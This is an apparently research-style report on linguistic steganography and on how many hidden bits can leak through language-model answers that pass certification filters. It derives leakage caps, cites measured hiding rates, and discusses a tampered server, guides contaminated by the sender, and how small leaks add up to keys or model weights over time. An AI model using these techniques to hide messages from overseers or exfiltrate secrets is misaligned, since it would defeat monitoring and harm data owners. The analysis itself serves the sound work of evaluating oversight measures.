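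A list of coin tosses for every possible text would be far too long to share, so the last step replaces it with a pseudorandom function. This function computes labels from a short key, and no efficient test can distinguish them from real coin tosses. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. If an efficient overseer could distinguish the sender's texts from ordinary ones, the same procedure would distinguish the computed labels from real coin tosses, which by assumption no efficient test can do.

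Hopper and colleagues also argued the converse, that secure hiding requires one-way functions. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) corrected this in *Hard Communication Channels for Steganography*, showing that secure hiding is possible without one-way functions if the sender has unlimited running time. The correction does not help an overseer, because it means hiding is possible under weaker assumptions than previously thought.

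### The entropy ceiling

A perfectly hidden message cannot be longer, on average, than the entropy of the visible text. In the sixteen-sentence example, someone who holds the key must be able to tell all the possible messages apart, so each message needs its own sentence. Sixteen sentences can therefore distinguish at most sixteen messages, or four bits.

The general argument takes one line. Let M be a random message of n bits, K the key, which is independent of M, and T the visible text. If the receiver always recovers M from T and K, then

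n = H(M | K) = I(M; T | K) ≤ H(T | K) ≤ H(T)

Here H is entropy, and I(M; T | K) is the number of bits that the text reveals about the message to someone with the key. The equalities hold because the key alone gives no information about the message, and the key and text together determine it. The first inequality holds because a text cannot reveal more bits than it contains. The second holds because knowing the key cannot make the text less predictable on average. Perfect hiding requires T to follow the approved distribution, so H(T) is the entropy of approved text.

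*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives the same limit from Cachin's definition and shows that, without noise, the capacity equals the entropy of the source. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive the limit for language models in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*. They point out that the entropy of the visible words sets the limit, since the receiver never sees the tokens behind them.

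The ceiling is an average, so a sender who hides the same number of bits in every sentence can get caught even while staying below it. Suppose that one approved sentence has probability 1/4 and twelve others have 1/16 each. The entropy is 3.5 bits, but hiding exactly three bits in every sentence would make the common sentence too rare. For any given key, the receiver has to read that sentence as one particular message out of eight. If the messages are random, it can appear at most 1/8 of the time, half as often as it should. Hopper and colleagues used this to build a test that catches any method of this kind that hides more bits in each block of text than the block's minimum entropy, which is 2 bits here.

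The sender can avoid the problem by letting the number of hidden bits vary. If the common sentence carries two bits and each of the others carries four, every sentence appears with its approved probability and the average is 3.5 bits. In general, a text can carry about as many hidden bits as its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability.

### A sender who can only draw samples

The sender in the existence proof needs to be able to draw samples, but does not need to know the probability of any text. This makes the theorem very general, but it also makes hiding slow. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proves that the number of samples such a sender needs grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each text. Hiding w bits per text takes at least c × 2^w samples, where c approaches about 0.18 as the method becomes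 fully secure and reliable. The paper also constructs a method that uses 2^w samples, so little room for improvement remains.

The number of draws grows exponentially with the length of the label because the sender does not know the channel. A text the sender invented might fall outside the channel, and an overseer who knows the channel could recognise it. The sender therefore has to draw texts from the source until one happens to carry the right label, which takes about 2^w draws for a label of w bits. Sending ten bits per text takes about a thousand draws, and sending twenty takes about a million.

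These numbers limit how much a sender can hide in each text, but not the total across many texts. A sender can hide a twenty-bit message by putting one bit in each of twenty texts, which takes about two draws per text. Someone using a chatbot through its normal interface can do roughly the same by regenerating each answer until a suitable one appears. They can leak a short secret over many answers with few regenerations per answer, but they cannot fit a long secret into a single answer.

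A tampered server avoids this inefficiency because it can read the model's probability for every token. Dedić and colleagues note that senders who know more about the channel can be much more efficient, and the experiments with language models support this.

### Measured rates

The rates below come from four papers from 2025 and 2026: the paper by Feng and colleagues, Yan and Murawaki's *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), Pang and Bai's *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), and Jiang's *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026). All the methods in the table aim to leave the model's distribution unchanged, and all the tests used a temperature of 1.0. Some tests let the model choose from its full vocabulary at each step, while others limited it to a fixed number of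 the most likely tokens.

| Source | Model | Task | Tokens allowed | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | Continuing English web text | All | 5.93 | 99.98% |
| Pang and Bai | Qwen2 | Chat instructions | All | 1.60 | 99.1% |
| Pang and Bai | Mistral v0.3 | Chat instructions | All | 0.79 | 98.4% |
| Pang and Bai | Llama 3 | Chat instructions | All | 0.67 | 99.2% |
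| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Continuing English film reviews | Top 16 | 1.67 | Not reported |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Continuing English film reviews | Top 128 | 2.66 | Not reported |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Continuing Chinese comments | Top 128 | 2.38 | Not reported |
| Jiang | Llama 3.2 3B | Continuing English web text | Top 16 | 1.67 | 56.7% |
| Jiang | Llama 3.2 3B | Continuing English web text | All | 2.67 | 88.1% |
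| Jiang | Qwen3 4B Base | Continuing Chinese web text | All | 3.57 | 93.6% |
| Jiang | llm-jp-3 3.7B | Continuing Japanese web text | All | 3.59 | 89.5% |

The best methods now use nearly all the available entropy, a recent improvement. In Yan and Murawaki's tests on GPT-2, earlier methods that also preserved the distribution exactly used between 39% and 97% of it. Because the best methods leave so little entropy unused, the amount a sender can hide depends mostly on how predictable the text is.

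Chat answers are very predictable. When Pang and Bai gave Llama 3 ordinary instructions in its chat format, the output had only about 0.6 bits of entropy per token. For most tokens, one candidate is so likely that choosing it conveys almost nothing. Feng and colleagues hid about four times that many bits per token in film reviews continued by a Llama 3 model of similar size, even though they allowed only the 128 most likely tokens. The difference probably comes from both the task and the extra training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, but these experiments do not separate the two.

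In Jiang's figures for Llama 3.2, the share of entropy used falls to 56.7% when only the 16 most likely tokens are allowed. Most of the drop comes from the restriction itself, because Jiang measures the share against the entropy of the full vocabulary. Even a method that hid bits without regard to ambiguous token boundaries reached only 60.7% under the same restriction.

Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.67 bits per token, is enough to leak a valuable secret. At that rate, a four-digit number, which takes a little over 13 bits, fits into about 20 tokens. A 200-token answer holds about 134 bits, enough for a typical encryption key. The same length of English web text from Llama 3.2 holds more than 500 bits.

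In all of these experiments, a separate program chose the tokens and embedded random test messages. The rates therefore measure how much a tampered server could hide, not how much a model could hide by itself, through its weights, on an honest server. To do that, the model would have to carry out something like the encryption internally, without controlling the random draws.

The receiver also has to do more work at these rates than in the existence proof. Pang and Bai assume that the receiver can compute the same token probabilities as the sender, which requires the same model and the same context. Jiang adds that the two computers' calculations must match to the last bit. But in the original construction by Hopper and colleagues, the receiver needs only the key and the texts in order. Keeping the model or the prompt from the receiver would therefore rule out these fast methods but would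 not close the channel.

Software can also fall short of the theory. Jiang notes that programs round probabilities, which can remove some very unlikely tokens and give detectors something to look for. The methods Jiang compares also stop generating text once the message is complete, and Jiang does not analyse what its length might reveal.

### Where one token ends and the next begins

Jiang's shares are lower than Yan and Murawaki's partly because Jiang's receiver gets only the text. Methods like Yan and Murawaki's assume the receiver knows which tokens the sender chose, but the same words can come from different tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "nobody", which can be a single token or "no" followed by "body". If the receiver splits the text differently from the sender, the two compute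 different probabilities from that point on, and the receiver can lose the message.

Such mix-ups are rare. In Jiang's tests, at most 11 tokens in 1,000 differed from the standard way of splitting the text. But a sender who wants to avoid every error has to guard against mix-ups at every step. Jiang's example is a sentence that begins "I'll call you this", where "week" and "weekend" are both likely next tokens. If the sender chooses "week" and then "end", the receiver will read "weekend". The probability of "end" after "week" is only 8 in a million, but the sender has to choose between "week" and "weekend" before knowing what will follow.

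The sender and the receiver can use shared random numbers to decide in advance whether a token may end at "week". The distribution stays correct, but that decision can no longer carry part of the message. In the example, this loses 0.21 bits for "week" alone and 0.44 of the 5.62 available bits for all such decisions together. Across the three languages, the average loss was 7.2% to 9.0% of the entropy.

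Jiang proved that this loss is unavoidable for any method that preserves the distribution exactly, never makes an error, works with every language model, and has the receiver follow only one way of splitting the text. SyncPool, an earlier method, met the same conditions but lost far more because it grouped together all tokens with a shared beginning. In English, a bare space is the beginning of nearly every word token. With the full vocabulary, SyncPool used only 12.9% of Llama 3.2's entropy, or 0.50 bits per token.

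A sender can recover most of the loss by relaxing one of the conditions. Feng and colleagues simultaneously follow several possible ways of splitting the text. In their tests on Qwen2.5, this left more than 97% of the entropy available for hiding. The method requires extra computation. With 128 tokens allowed, Llama 3 had to run more than twice for each token of output.

A sender who can tolerate occasional failures can ignore the ambiguity. When Jiang tested this with the full vocabulary, the rate for Llama 3.2 rose to 3.22 bits per token, or 96.8% of the entropy. Across all vocabulary settings, the receiver failed to recover 19 of 600 messages in English, 21 in Chinese and 48 in Japanese.

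## How many bits can leak through a certified model?

A certificate that holds for every secret limits the leak to about k bits per token. In the medical experiment k was 5.35, so an answer of 100 tokens could leak up to 535 bits, enough for four 128-bit encryption keys. The entropy of the text also limits the leak, and most text has less than 5.35 bits of entropy per token, so at this setting the certificate lowers the limit by little or nothing. A threshold low enough to reduce the leak further would probably reject most legitimate medical answers.

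Neither Emde and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues calculate how many bits can leak. The estimate below is new and uses only VALID's theorem and some standard facts from information theory.

### From a ceiling on each text to a cap on the leak

Write M(y|s) for the probability that the certified system returns the text y when the secret is s. VALID's theorem says that for every s,

M(y|s) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

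where N is the number of tokens in y and T is the number of attempts. The right-hand side does not contain s, which makes this a per-secret guarantee. It applies to a secret in the prompt, because the theorem covers every prompt. It also applies to a secret in the weights of the general model L, because the proof puts no conditions on L. If the sender and the receiver share a key, the ceiling holds for each combination of message and key.

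The next step is to turn a ceiling on single texts into a limit on what the receiver learns. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a measure called maximal leakage. It is the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise somebody's chance of guessing the secret, or anything that depends on the secret, expressed in bits. If the leak is 10 bits, a one-in-a-million guess can improve to about one in a thousand at best. They prove that

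leak = log₂ of the sum, over all outputs y, of the largest M(y|s) for any s

The formula is easy to check when there are n equally likely secrets. Without an answer, the receiver guesses correctly with probability 1/n. A receiver who sees the answer y should guess the secret under which y is most likely, and will be right with probability 1/n times the sum in the formula. The sum is therefore the factor by which seeing the answer raises the chance of a correct guess. The theorem shows that no other distribution over the secrets, and no other target for the guess, gives a larger factor.

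Now put VALID's ceiling into the sum. For texts of at most N tokens, each term is at most 2^(kN) · T · G(y). G's probabilities add up to no more than 1, so all these terms together come to at most 2^(kN) · T. The system has one other possible output, "Abstained", which adds at most 1. Therefore

leak ≤ log₂(2^(kN) · T + 1)

The cap is kN + log₂ T bits, plus a term for the choice to abstain, which is less than one bit when k is above zero. With k = 1, N = 100 tokens and T = 5 attempts, the cap is about 102.3 bits. The sum runs over texts of every length up to N, so it includes anything the sender conveys through an answer's length.

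Maximal leakage suits an overseer who knows little about the receiver. It depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely each one is. Issa and colleagues also show that the value stays the same if the receiver decides what to guess only after seeing the answer, or gets several guesses. Maximal leakage is never smaller than the capacity, so a cap on it also caps reliable transmission. For example, the editor who flips the parity of 11% of texts leaves a capacity of 0.5 bits per text. The receiver's chance of guessing one hidden bit still rises from 50% to 89%, a factor of 1.78, so the maximal leakage is 0.83 bits.

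A cleverer guide cannot certify a smaller leak than the real one. Issa and colleagues point out that maximal leakage equals the smallest maximum divergence that any reference distribution can achieve against all the secrets at once. If a system leaks 10 bits, for example, no choice of G will produce a valid total allowance below 10 bits.

### Four diagnoses and sixteen sentences

The health service that ends each answer with one of sixteen equally likely sentences shows how the cap works. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses and the sender wants to reveal which. The certificate sets a total allowance of kN + log₂ T for the sentence, and the service must always end with one of the sixteen.

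| Total allowance | Highest probability of any sentence | Fewest sentences per diagnosis | Largest leak | Receiver's best chance of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/16 | 16 | 0 bits | 1/4 |
| 1 bit | 1/8 | 8 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 |

With no allowance, the sender has to use all sixteen sentences equally often for every diagnosis, so the sentence reveals nothing. With one bit, the sender can use sentences 0 to 7 for the first two diagnoses and 8 to 15 for the other two, so the receiver learns which pair the diagnosis belongs to. With two bits, the sender can use a separate set of four sentences for each diagnosis, and the receiver learns the exact diagnosis.

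In all three cases, every sentence has an average probability of 1/16 across the four diagnoses. An overseer who checks only that average could not distinguish a service that leaks nothing from one that leaks the full diagnosis.

Abstention complicates the first row, because it lets information leak even when k = 0. Suppose there are eight diagnoses, with two sentences each. For a given diagnosis, L gives its two sentences probability 1/16 each and puts the remaining 7/8 on gibberish, which VALID rejects. The two sentences pass, because L gives them no more probability than G does. With one attempt, a sentence that identifies the diagnosis gets through one time in eight. With eight attempts, one gets through 66% of the time. So the terms for T and for abstention in the formula reflect something a sender can use. This would be hard to hide, though, since the service would abstain on a third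 of all requests even after eight attempts.

### What a bound on relative entropy would give

An overseer may have a weaker kind of guarantee, which limits relative entropy instead of the maximum. Suppose that for every secret, the average of log₂ M(y|s)/G(y) over the system's own outputs is at most K bits. A standard identity then gives a limit. If M̄ is the output distribution averaged over the secrets, then

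average over s of D(M_s‖G) = I(S;Y) + D(M̄‖G)

Here M_s is the output distribution for the secret s, and I(S;Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that an answer reveals about the secret. The last term cannot be negative, so the mutual information is at most K. This holds however likely each secret is, so the capacity is also at most K. The capacity equals the smallest K that any reference distribution could achieve, which is why information theorists also call it an information radius.

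For long-run reliable transmission, this version loses nothing and can even be tighter, because relative entropy never exceeds the maximum divergence. What it loses is protection against rare, complete disclosures. Compare two systems that hold a 128-bit key:

- One always reveals the first 16 bits of the key and nothing else.
- The other writes out the whole key one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing.

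Each system has a relative entropy of 16 bits when measured against a guide that matches its average output. But the receiver's chance of knowing the whole key is 1 in 2¹¹² with the first system and at least 1 in 8 with the second. The maximum divergence is 16 bits for the first and 128 for the second. Issa and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that mutual information understates leaks.

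The order of the two distributions also matters. Cachin's definition of security averages over innocent texts rather than over the system's outputs, so a system that writes out its secret one time in eight, in a text the approved distribution would never produce, scores only 0.19 bits on this measure, however long the secret is.

A relative entropy bound is also harder to enforce in practice. VALID can enforce a maximum by testing one text at a time, but relative entropy is an average, which no test on a single text can enforce. An overseer would have to establish the bound in some other way for every secret the sender might hold.

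### How much of the allowance a sender can use

The upper bound is close to what a sender could achieve, as we can see by counting texts. Let h be G's entropy per token. Nearly all long texts drawn from G have a probability close to 2^(−hN), so there are about 2^(hN) such typical texts.

With 100 tokens and h = 3, there are about 2³⁰⁰ typical texts, each with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. If k = 1 and T = 1, the ceiling on each text's probability is about 2⁻²⁰⁰. The probabilities for each secret must add up to 1, so each secret needs at least 2²⁰⁰ texts. The typical texts can therefore be divided among 2³⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ different secrets without overlap, which lets the sender transmit the full allowance of 100 bits.

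With k = 5.35, the ceiling on each typical text's probability is above 1, so it has no effect. The sender can assign each secret its own text and transmit 300 bits, a limit set by the number of typical texts. In general, a sender who uses text typical of G can transmit about min(k, h) bits per token.

Such a sender would pass VALID's test every time. For each secret, L draws from G's distribution restricted to that secret's group of texts. This raises the probability of each text in the group by a factor of 2^(kN), the most the threshold allows. If the secrets are equally likely, the output averaged over them has the same distribution as G's.

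The counting argument proves only that the capacity exists, not that training could produce a model that divides up its texts so neatly or that such a model would arise by accident. But many secrets would need only part of that capacity. With k = 5.35, three tokens have room for a four-digit number. Fairoze and colleagues recovered such numbers from commercial models that had not been instructed to hide them in their answers.

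A sender who doesn't care about looking typical can exceed h. Suppose that at each step G gives one token a probability of 3/4 and eight others 1/32 each. The entropy is about 1.6 bits per token. The rarer tokens have only 5 bits of surprise, so with k = 5.35 VALID accepts any sequence of these nine tokens, even one that L produces with certainty. By using all nine equally often, the sender transmits log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per token. The common token would then appear one time in nine instead of three times in four, which an overseer who counts tokens would notice quickly. VALID doesn't count tokens, so the certificate alone guarantees only the cap of k bits per token.

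### What the medical threshold allows

With k = 5.35, the cap depends on the length of the answer. About two thirds of the medical test answers that Emde and colleagues used had between 15 and 38 tokens, which puts the cap between 80 and 203 bits. For a 24-token answer, the cap is high enough to allow a 128-bit key.

Emde and colleagues do not report the entropy of the medical answers, so the best available estimate of how much those answers could hide comes from the hiding experiments on other text, which ran at the same temperature. Only GPT-2's web text, at 593 bits per 100 tokens, held more than the certificate's allowance of 535 bits, and there the certificate would cut the hidden message by about a tenth. For all the other models, the allowance is between one and a half and eight times what the sender hid. Medical answers from Llama-3-8B most likely fall within the range of the Llama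 results, which ran from 67 to 267 bits. In that case the certificate does not restrict the sender any more than the entropy ceiling already does.

The guide, G, has GPT-2's architecture and does not take the question as input, so its entropy may be well above that of Llama's answers. A sender who only had to imitate G might be able to hide more bits than the Llama figures suggest. But an overseer who sees both question and answer would expect something like Llama's normal answer, so the Llama figures better indicate how much a sender can hide unnoticed.

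The units are also uncertain. Emde and colleagues write the acceptance test with "log" and do not state the base. Their theorem has a factor of 2^(kN), and the proof works only if the base is 2, but machine-learning software usually returns natural logarithms. If the experiments used those, a threshold of 5.35 would be about 7.72 bits per token, and the cap for 100 tokens would be 772 bits instead of 535. The conclusion would still hold, by a wider margin.

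A certificate can make off-topic text 10¹⁹ times less likely and still leave this much room for hidden bits. The strong results come from G giving off-topic text tiny probabilities, but the cap on hidden bits depends on the sum of G's probabilities over all texts, which is always 1. Moving probability from tax advice to medical advice therefore tightens the certificate on tax advice without changing the cap.

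### How low would the threshold have to be?

The guarantee would restrict a sender who writes ordinary chat answers only if k fell below about 0.67, the rate Pang and Bai measured for Llama 3. Protecting a short secret requires a much smaller k. Suppose the overseer wants a receiver who sees one 100-token answer to have less than a 1% chance of guessing a four-digit number. Without the answer, the chance is 1 in 10,000, so the answer may raise it by at most a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Over 100 tokens, that requires k to be at most about 0.07.

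The drawback is that a certified model wrongly rejects some answers. Four published results, all with VALID guides trained on the full medical dataset, roughly show how the rate of wrong rejections changes with k, because Zhang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each type of off-topic text they tested.

| Threshold k | Medical answers wrongly rejected | Off-topic text used to choose or test k | Source |
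|---|---|---|---|
| 5.35 | 1% | General-knowledge answers | Emde and colleagues |
| 4.8 | 2.7% | General knowledge and chatbot conversations | Zhang and colleagues |
| 4.3 | 6.4% | Mathematics questions | Zhang and colleagues |
| 3.6 | 17.1% | Mathematics in clinical stories | Zhang and colleagues |

A bell curve fits these points well. If the gap between L and G on medical answers has a mean of about 2.4 bits per token and a standard deviation of about 1.3, the curve matches all four rejection rates to within about half a percentage point. Extending it to lower thresholds gives a rejection rate of about 31% at k = 3, 91% at k = 0.67 and 97% at k = 0.07. Nobody has measured rejections at such low thresholds, and four points from slightly different tests are weak evidence for extrapolating this far. Still, the curve would have to be badly wrong for k = 0.67 to be usable with this guide. With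 natural logarithms, the estimated rejection rates would be slightly higher.

Training the guide on more data lowers the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues trained VALID guides on 5,000 medical answers, the best threshold was 8.4. With 200,000 answers it was 4.8, at nearly the same rate of wrong rejections. If each doubling of the data kept lowering the threshold by the same amount, reaching 0.67 would take about 14 million answers. The real number is probably higher, since gains from more data usually shrink.

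Even unlimited data would not reduce k to zero, because an honest answer depends on its question. The identity used for relative entropy also applies here, with questions in place of secrets. The gap between L and G, averaged over honest answers, is the information an answer carries about its question plus a penalty for G's failure to match L's average output, and training can remove only the penalty.

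Suppose users ask a million equally likely questions and no two share an answer. A perfect G spreads its probability over all the answers, so L gives the answer to each question a million times the probability that G does, a gap of 20 bits. VALID therefore rejects every honest answer unless kN is at least 20, which is enough for a sender to transmit a six-digit number. VALID cannot distinguish variation caused by the question from variation caused by a secret.

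A guide that also saw the question would not need this allowance, and the cap would still hold for secrets that aren't in the question. But the certificate would no longer protect against hostile prompts.

Raising T, the number of attempts the model gets, from 1 to 32 adds only 5 bits to the cap, but extra attempts help less than they would if rejections were random. If VALID rejected 91% of answers at random, 32 attempts would reduce the share of requests with no answer to 5%, with about 11 draws per request. In the medical experiment, five attempts only halved the rate of wrong rejections, whereas an independent 10% chance of rejection on each attempt would have left only one request in 100,000 without an answer. The small gain in the experiment suggests that VALID rejects most answers to certain questions, probably those whose answers are the most specific, and extra attempts don't help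 much with those.

Another option is to cap the total gap for each answer instead of the gap per token, as Vyas and colleagues do for copyright. Long answers could then leak no more than short ones. But at an average gap of 2.4 bits per token, an honest medical answer would reach a 10-bit cap after about four tokens.

### A server that picks the text

The derivation, like VALID's proof, assumes honest sampling. In the example with sixteen sentences, let L and G both give each sentence probability 1/16, and set k = 0 and T = 1. The certificate allows no leak through the choice of sentence. But every sentence passes the test, so a server that picks its own random numbers can transmit 4 bits per answer, the full entropy of the sentence.

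With real text, such a server can choose any answer that L might normally give and that VALID doesn't reject. The amount it can hide depends on L's entropy and hardly at all on k. The hiding experiments measured this kind of sender, so at a usable threshold their rates apply almost unchanged to a certified model. Lowering k would leave fewer texts to choose from, but the server would still send a chosen text every time. A server under the sender's control could also skip the test.

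### A guide that has learned from the sender

G must not depend on the secret either. The medical guide may fail this condition, because Emde and colleagues trained it partly on L's answers.

If L's weights contain a secret that affects L's wording, G can learn that wording from its training data. Suppose that L was already using a different group of four sentences for each of the four diagnoses when it produced that data. G would learn to give each of the four sentences for the secret diagnosis a probability of 1/4. L and G would then have the same output distribution, and a certificate with k = 0 would let through 2 bits.

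The derivation extends to a G that varies with the secret. The largest M(y|s) is then at most 2^(kN) · T times the largest G(y|s), so the leak is at most kN + log₂ T, plus whatever a text drawn from G would leak, plus the small term for abstention. The extra leak through G is possible only for secrets that could influence G's training. If a patient's number enters the prompt after training, G cannot depend on it and the original cap holds.

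Emde and colleagues have released two versions of the medical guide, one trained only on the dataset's own answers and one trained further on responses from Llama-3-8B. An overseer worried about L's weights could use the first. That would probably widen the gap between L and G on honest answers, so the overseer would have to raise the threshold or accept more rejections. Even then, anyone who could tamper with the dataset might influence both models.

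PRISM's guides raise a similar concern because they start from Llama-3.2-1B, a model from the same family as L. A secret in the training data of both models could affect them in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting from Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from a different developer. The classifier version still worked almost perfectly, wrongly rejecting 0.1% of medical answers. A guide from an unrelated family is therefore feasible, although large training datasets often overlap.

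### Scores that are not probabilities

The cap also requires G's values to sum to at most 1 over all texts, but the scores from PRISM's binary classifier are not guaranteed to do this. If the scores for texts of up to N tokens sum to Z, the cap becomes kN + log₂ T + log₂ Z, where Z is unknown.

One result shows how large Z must be. In the test with mathematics questions, the classifier's best threshold was −1.1, and it wrongly rejected only 0.1% of medical answers. If the scores were probabilities, the chance of returning any 100-token answer at all in one attempt would be at most 2⁻¹¹⁰, and the system would abstain practically every time. But it accepts nearly all medical answers, so the scores for texts of that length must sum to roughly 2¹¹⁰ or more. We therefore can't infer anything about the leak from the negative threshold. For hidden messages, the classifier only filters texts one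 at a time, and the entropy ceiling is the only remaining limit.

PRISM's other three versions remain language models, so the derivation applies to them. In the two tests with mathematics questions, their best thresholds ranged from 4.8 to 149.2. The highest came from gradient ascent, which pushes the probability of off-topic text so low that even a very high threshold excludes it. A cap of 149.2 bits per token does not limit leakage, because a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits. Zhang and colleagues chose all these thresholds to separate topics, so gradient ascent might lose fewer medical answers than VALID does when the threshold is lowered. Measuring gradient ascent's rejection rate at thresholds below 1 would show whether a better guide can make the cap useful.

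## What do small leaks add up to over many answers?

The total permitted leak grows in proportion to the number of answers. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests per second. If a certificate allows one bit per answer, that service can leak 864,000 bits a day, enough for 6,750 encryption keys of 128 bits. VALID limits only the leak from each answer, so an overseer who wants to protect a secret for any length of time has to limit the total.

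### Why the leaks add up

VALID's ceiling on a text holds for every prompt, and a prompt can contain earlier answers. The probability that the system returns first y₁ and then y₂, each of at most N tokens, is therefore at most

[2^(kN) · T · G(y₁)] × [2^(kN) · T · G(y₂)]

Summing over all pairs of texts, including abstentions, gives exactly twice the cap for one answer. The cap for n answers is n times the cap for one.

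The same rule holds for maximal leakage in general. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves that if one output leaks at most k₁ bits and a second leaks at most k₂, together they leak at most k₁ + k₂, even when the second depends on the first. The proof needs the k₂ limit to hold for every possible first output. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) extends the result to any number of outputs.

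The health service with sixteen closing sentences shows why that condition is there. Suppose the first answer ends with a randomly drawn sentence, number 0110. The sender encrypts the diagnosis, 1011, with 0110 as the key and ends the second answer with sentence 1101. Either answer alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing, but anyone who has both can work out the diagnosis. An overseer who measured each answer's leak separately and added the results would get a total of zero. A per-secret guarantee that holds for every prompt avoids this mistake, because once the first sentence is in the prompt, the diagnosis completely determines the second sentence.

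Leaks far smaller than one bit also add up. Suppose there are sixteen possible diagnoses, and for each one the sender avoids a different one of sixteen sentences and uses the other fifteen equally often. No sentence is more than 16/15 times as likely as it should be, an excess of 0.093 bits. If the sender and receiver use a shared key to reshuffle the numbering before every answer, each sentence still appears one time in sixteen overall. Each answer rules out one wrong diagnosis, though sometimes one that was already ruled out, so it takes about 50 answers on average until only the true one is left. No method limited to 0.093 bits per answer could guarantee identifying the diagnosis in fewer than 43 answers.

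Adding up caps overstates the leak when a sender repeats the same information. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) shows that with repeated independent, noisy observations of the same data, the leak approaches a limit exponentially fast. With the editor who flips the parity of 11% of texts, a majority vote over five texts raises the receiver's chance of guessing a hidden bit from 89% to 98.9%. Five caps of 0.83 bits add up to more than 4 bits, although the receiver can learn only one. A sender who puts new information into each answer can get much closer to the sum of the caps.

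Setting VALID's threshold to zero doesn't stop the accumulation. With k = 0 and one attempt, abstentions still allow one bit per answer, so the strictest version of the example would also allow 864,000 bits a day. If the overseer could guarantee that the system abstains on at most 1% of requests whatever the secret is, the cap would fall to log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits per answer, which is still about 12,400 bits a day.

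### How large is a secret?

The size of a secret in bits depends on how many possibilities there are and how likely each one is. A yes or no takes one bit. English prose takes roughly one bit per character, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used language models to measure an average surprise of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. At three to four characters per token, this is consistent with Shannon's estimate. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) measured 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for GPT-5's, without using a language model.

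The table shows how long each secret would take at one bit per answer and ten answers per second.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | One answer |
| Four-digit number | 13.3 bits | 1.4 seconds |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 13 seconds |
| Page of 3,000 characters | 3,000 bits | 5 minutes |
| Novel of 450,000 characters | 450,000 bits | 12.5 hours |
| Weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each | 128 billion bits | About 400 years |

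The last row covers model weights, the kind of secret that Rinberg and colleagues' attacker wants to smuggle out. At one bit per answer, the weights are safe in practice. But one bit is optimistic for an overseer who uses VALID at the medical threshold, where the entropy of the text probably limits the leak more tightly than VALID does. If each answer leaked 67 bits, the amount experimenters hid in 100 tokens of Llama 3's chat answers, leaking the weights would take about six years. With a hundred times the traffic, it would take about three weeks.

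### What the receiver already knows

The figure for English assumes that the receiver already knows the language. A receiver who didn't would need log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for each character in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Knowing English removes about four fifths of that. A receiver who also has an old version of a confidential document needs only the changes.

If the receiver has a shortlist of possible secrets, the sender can leak fewer bits, even without having seen the list. Suppose the receiver has narrowed a password down to 1,000 candidates. The sender can transmit a 20-bit fingerprint, a number computed from the password by a method they agreed on beforehand. The receiver computes the fingerprint of every candidate and keeps the one that matches. The chance that any wrong candidate also matches is about 0.1%, however long the password is.

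A receiver who can check guesses also needs fewer leaked bits. If the receiver can try a trillion keys, about 2⁴⁰, then 88 bits of a 128-bit key are enough, because the other 40 can be found by trial and error.

The same leak can be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it. A leak of 7 bits can raise one reader's chance of guessing the secret from one in a million to only about one in 8,000, but it can raise another's from one in 200 to 64%. An overseer who bases the leakage limit on the raw length of the secret will usually set it too high.

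### Copyright guarantees under repeated queries

Near access-freeness limits how much more likely a model can be to produce a text than a model trained without the protected work. This limit, k, applies to one answer at a time. Cohen proved that a user can recover the entire training set from a model that meets the standard, even if k is fixed and arbitrarily small.

In the construction, the "safe" model outputs random bits. When k is at least 1, each query returns as many of the dataset's next bits as k allows. When k is below 1, each query returns a single bit that is slightly biased towards the right value. At k = 0.1, that bit is right 53.6% of the time. The user queries the same position repeatedly, takes the majority answer, and moves on to the next position.

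Reaching 99% confidence in one bit takes about 1,000 queries at that setting, whereas the additive cap would permit it after ten. The gap is large because a one-bit output leaves the sender little room to use the allowance efficiently. The sender who avoided one sentence in sixteen had almost the same allowance per answer and came close to the limit. Real answers have far more than sixteen possible wordings, so an overseer shouldn't expect leaks to be as slow as in Cohen's example.

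There is also experimental evidence, which Cohen reviews, that repeated queries can make copying much more likely under a variant of the CP-k algorithm.

Later work has tried to set a single budget for an entire answer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) defines a total budget K, measured relative to a safe model, that holds for every prompt and every length up to a maximum. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) points out that such a budget certifies nothing about a work whose surprise under the safe model is K or less. A per-token budget grows with the text, and at the published setting it gave no protection to any of the protected passages in the paper's tests. The same reasoning applies to a series of answers. At 0.1 bits per answer, the certificate stops protecting a 128-bit key after 1,280 answers, or about two minutes at ten per second.

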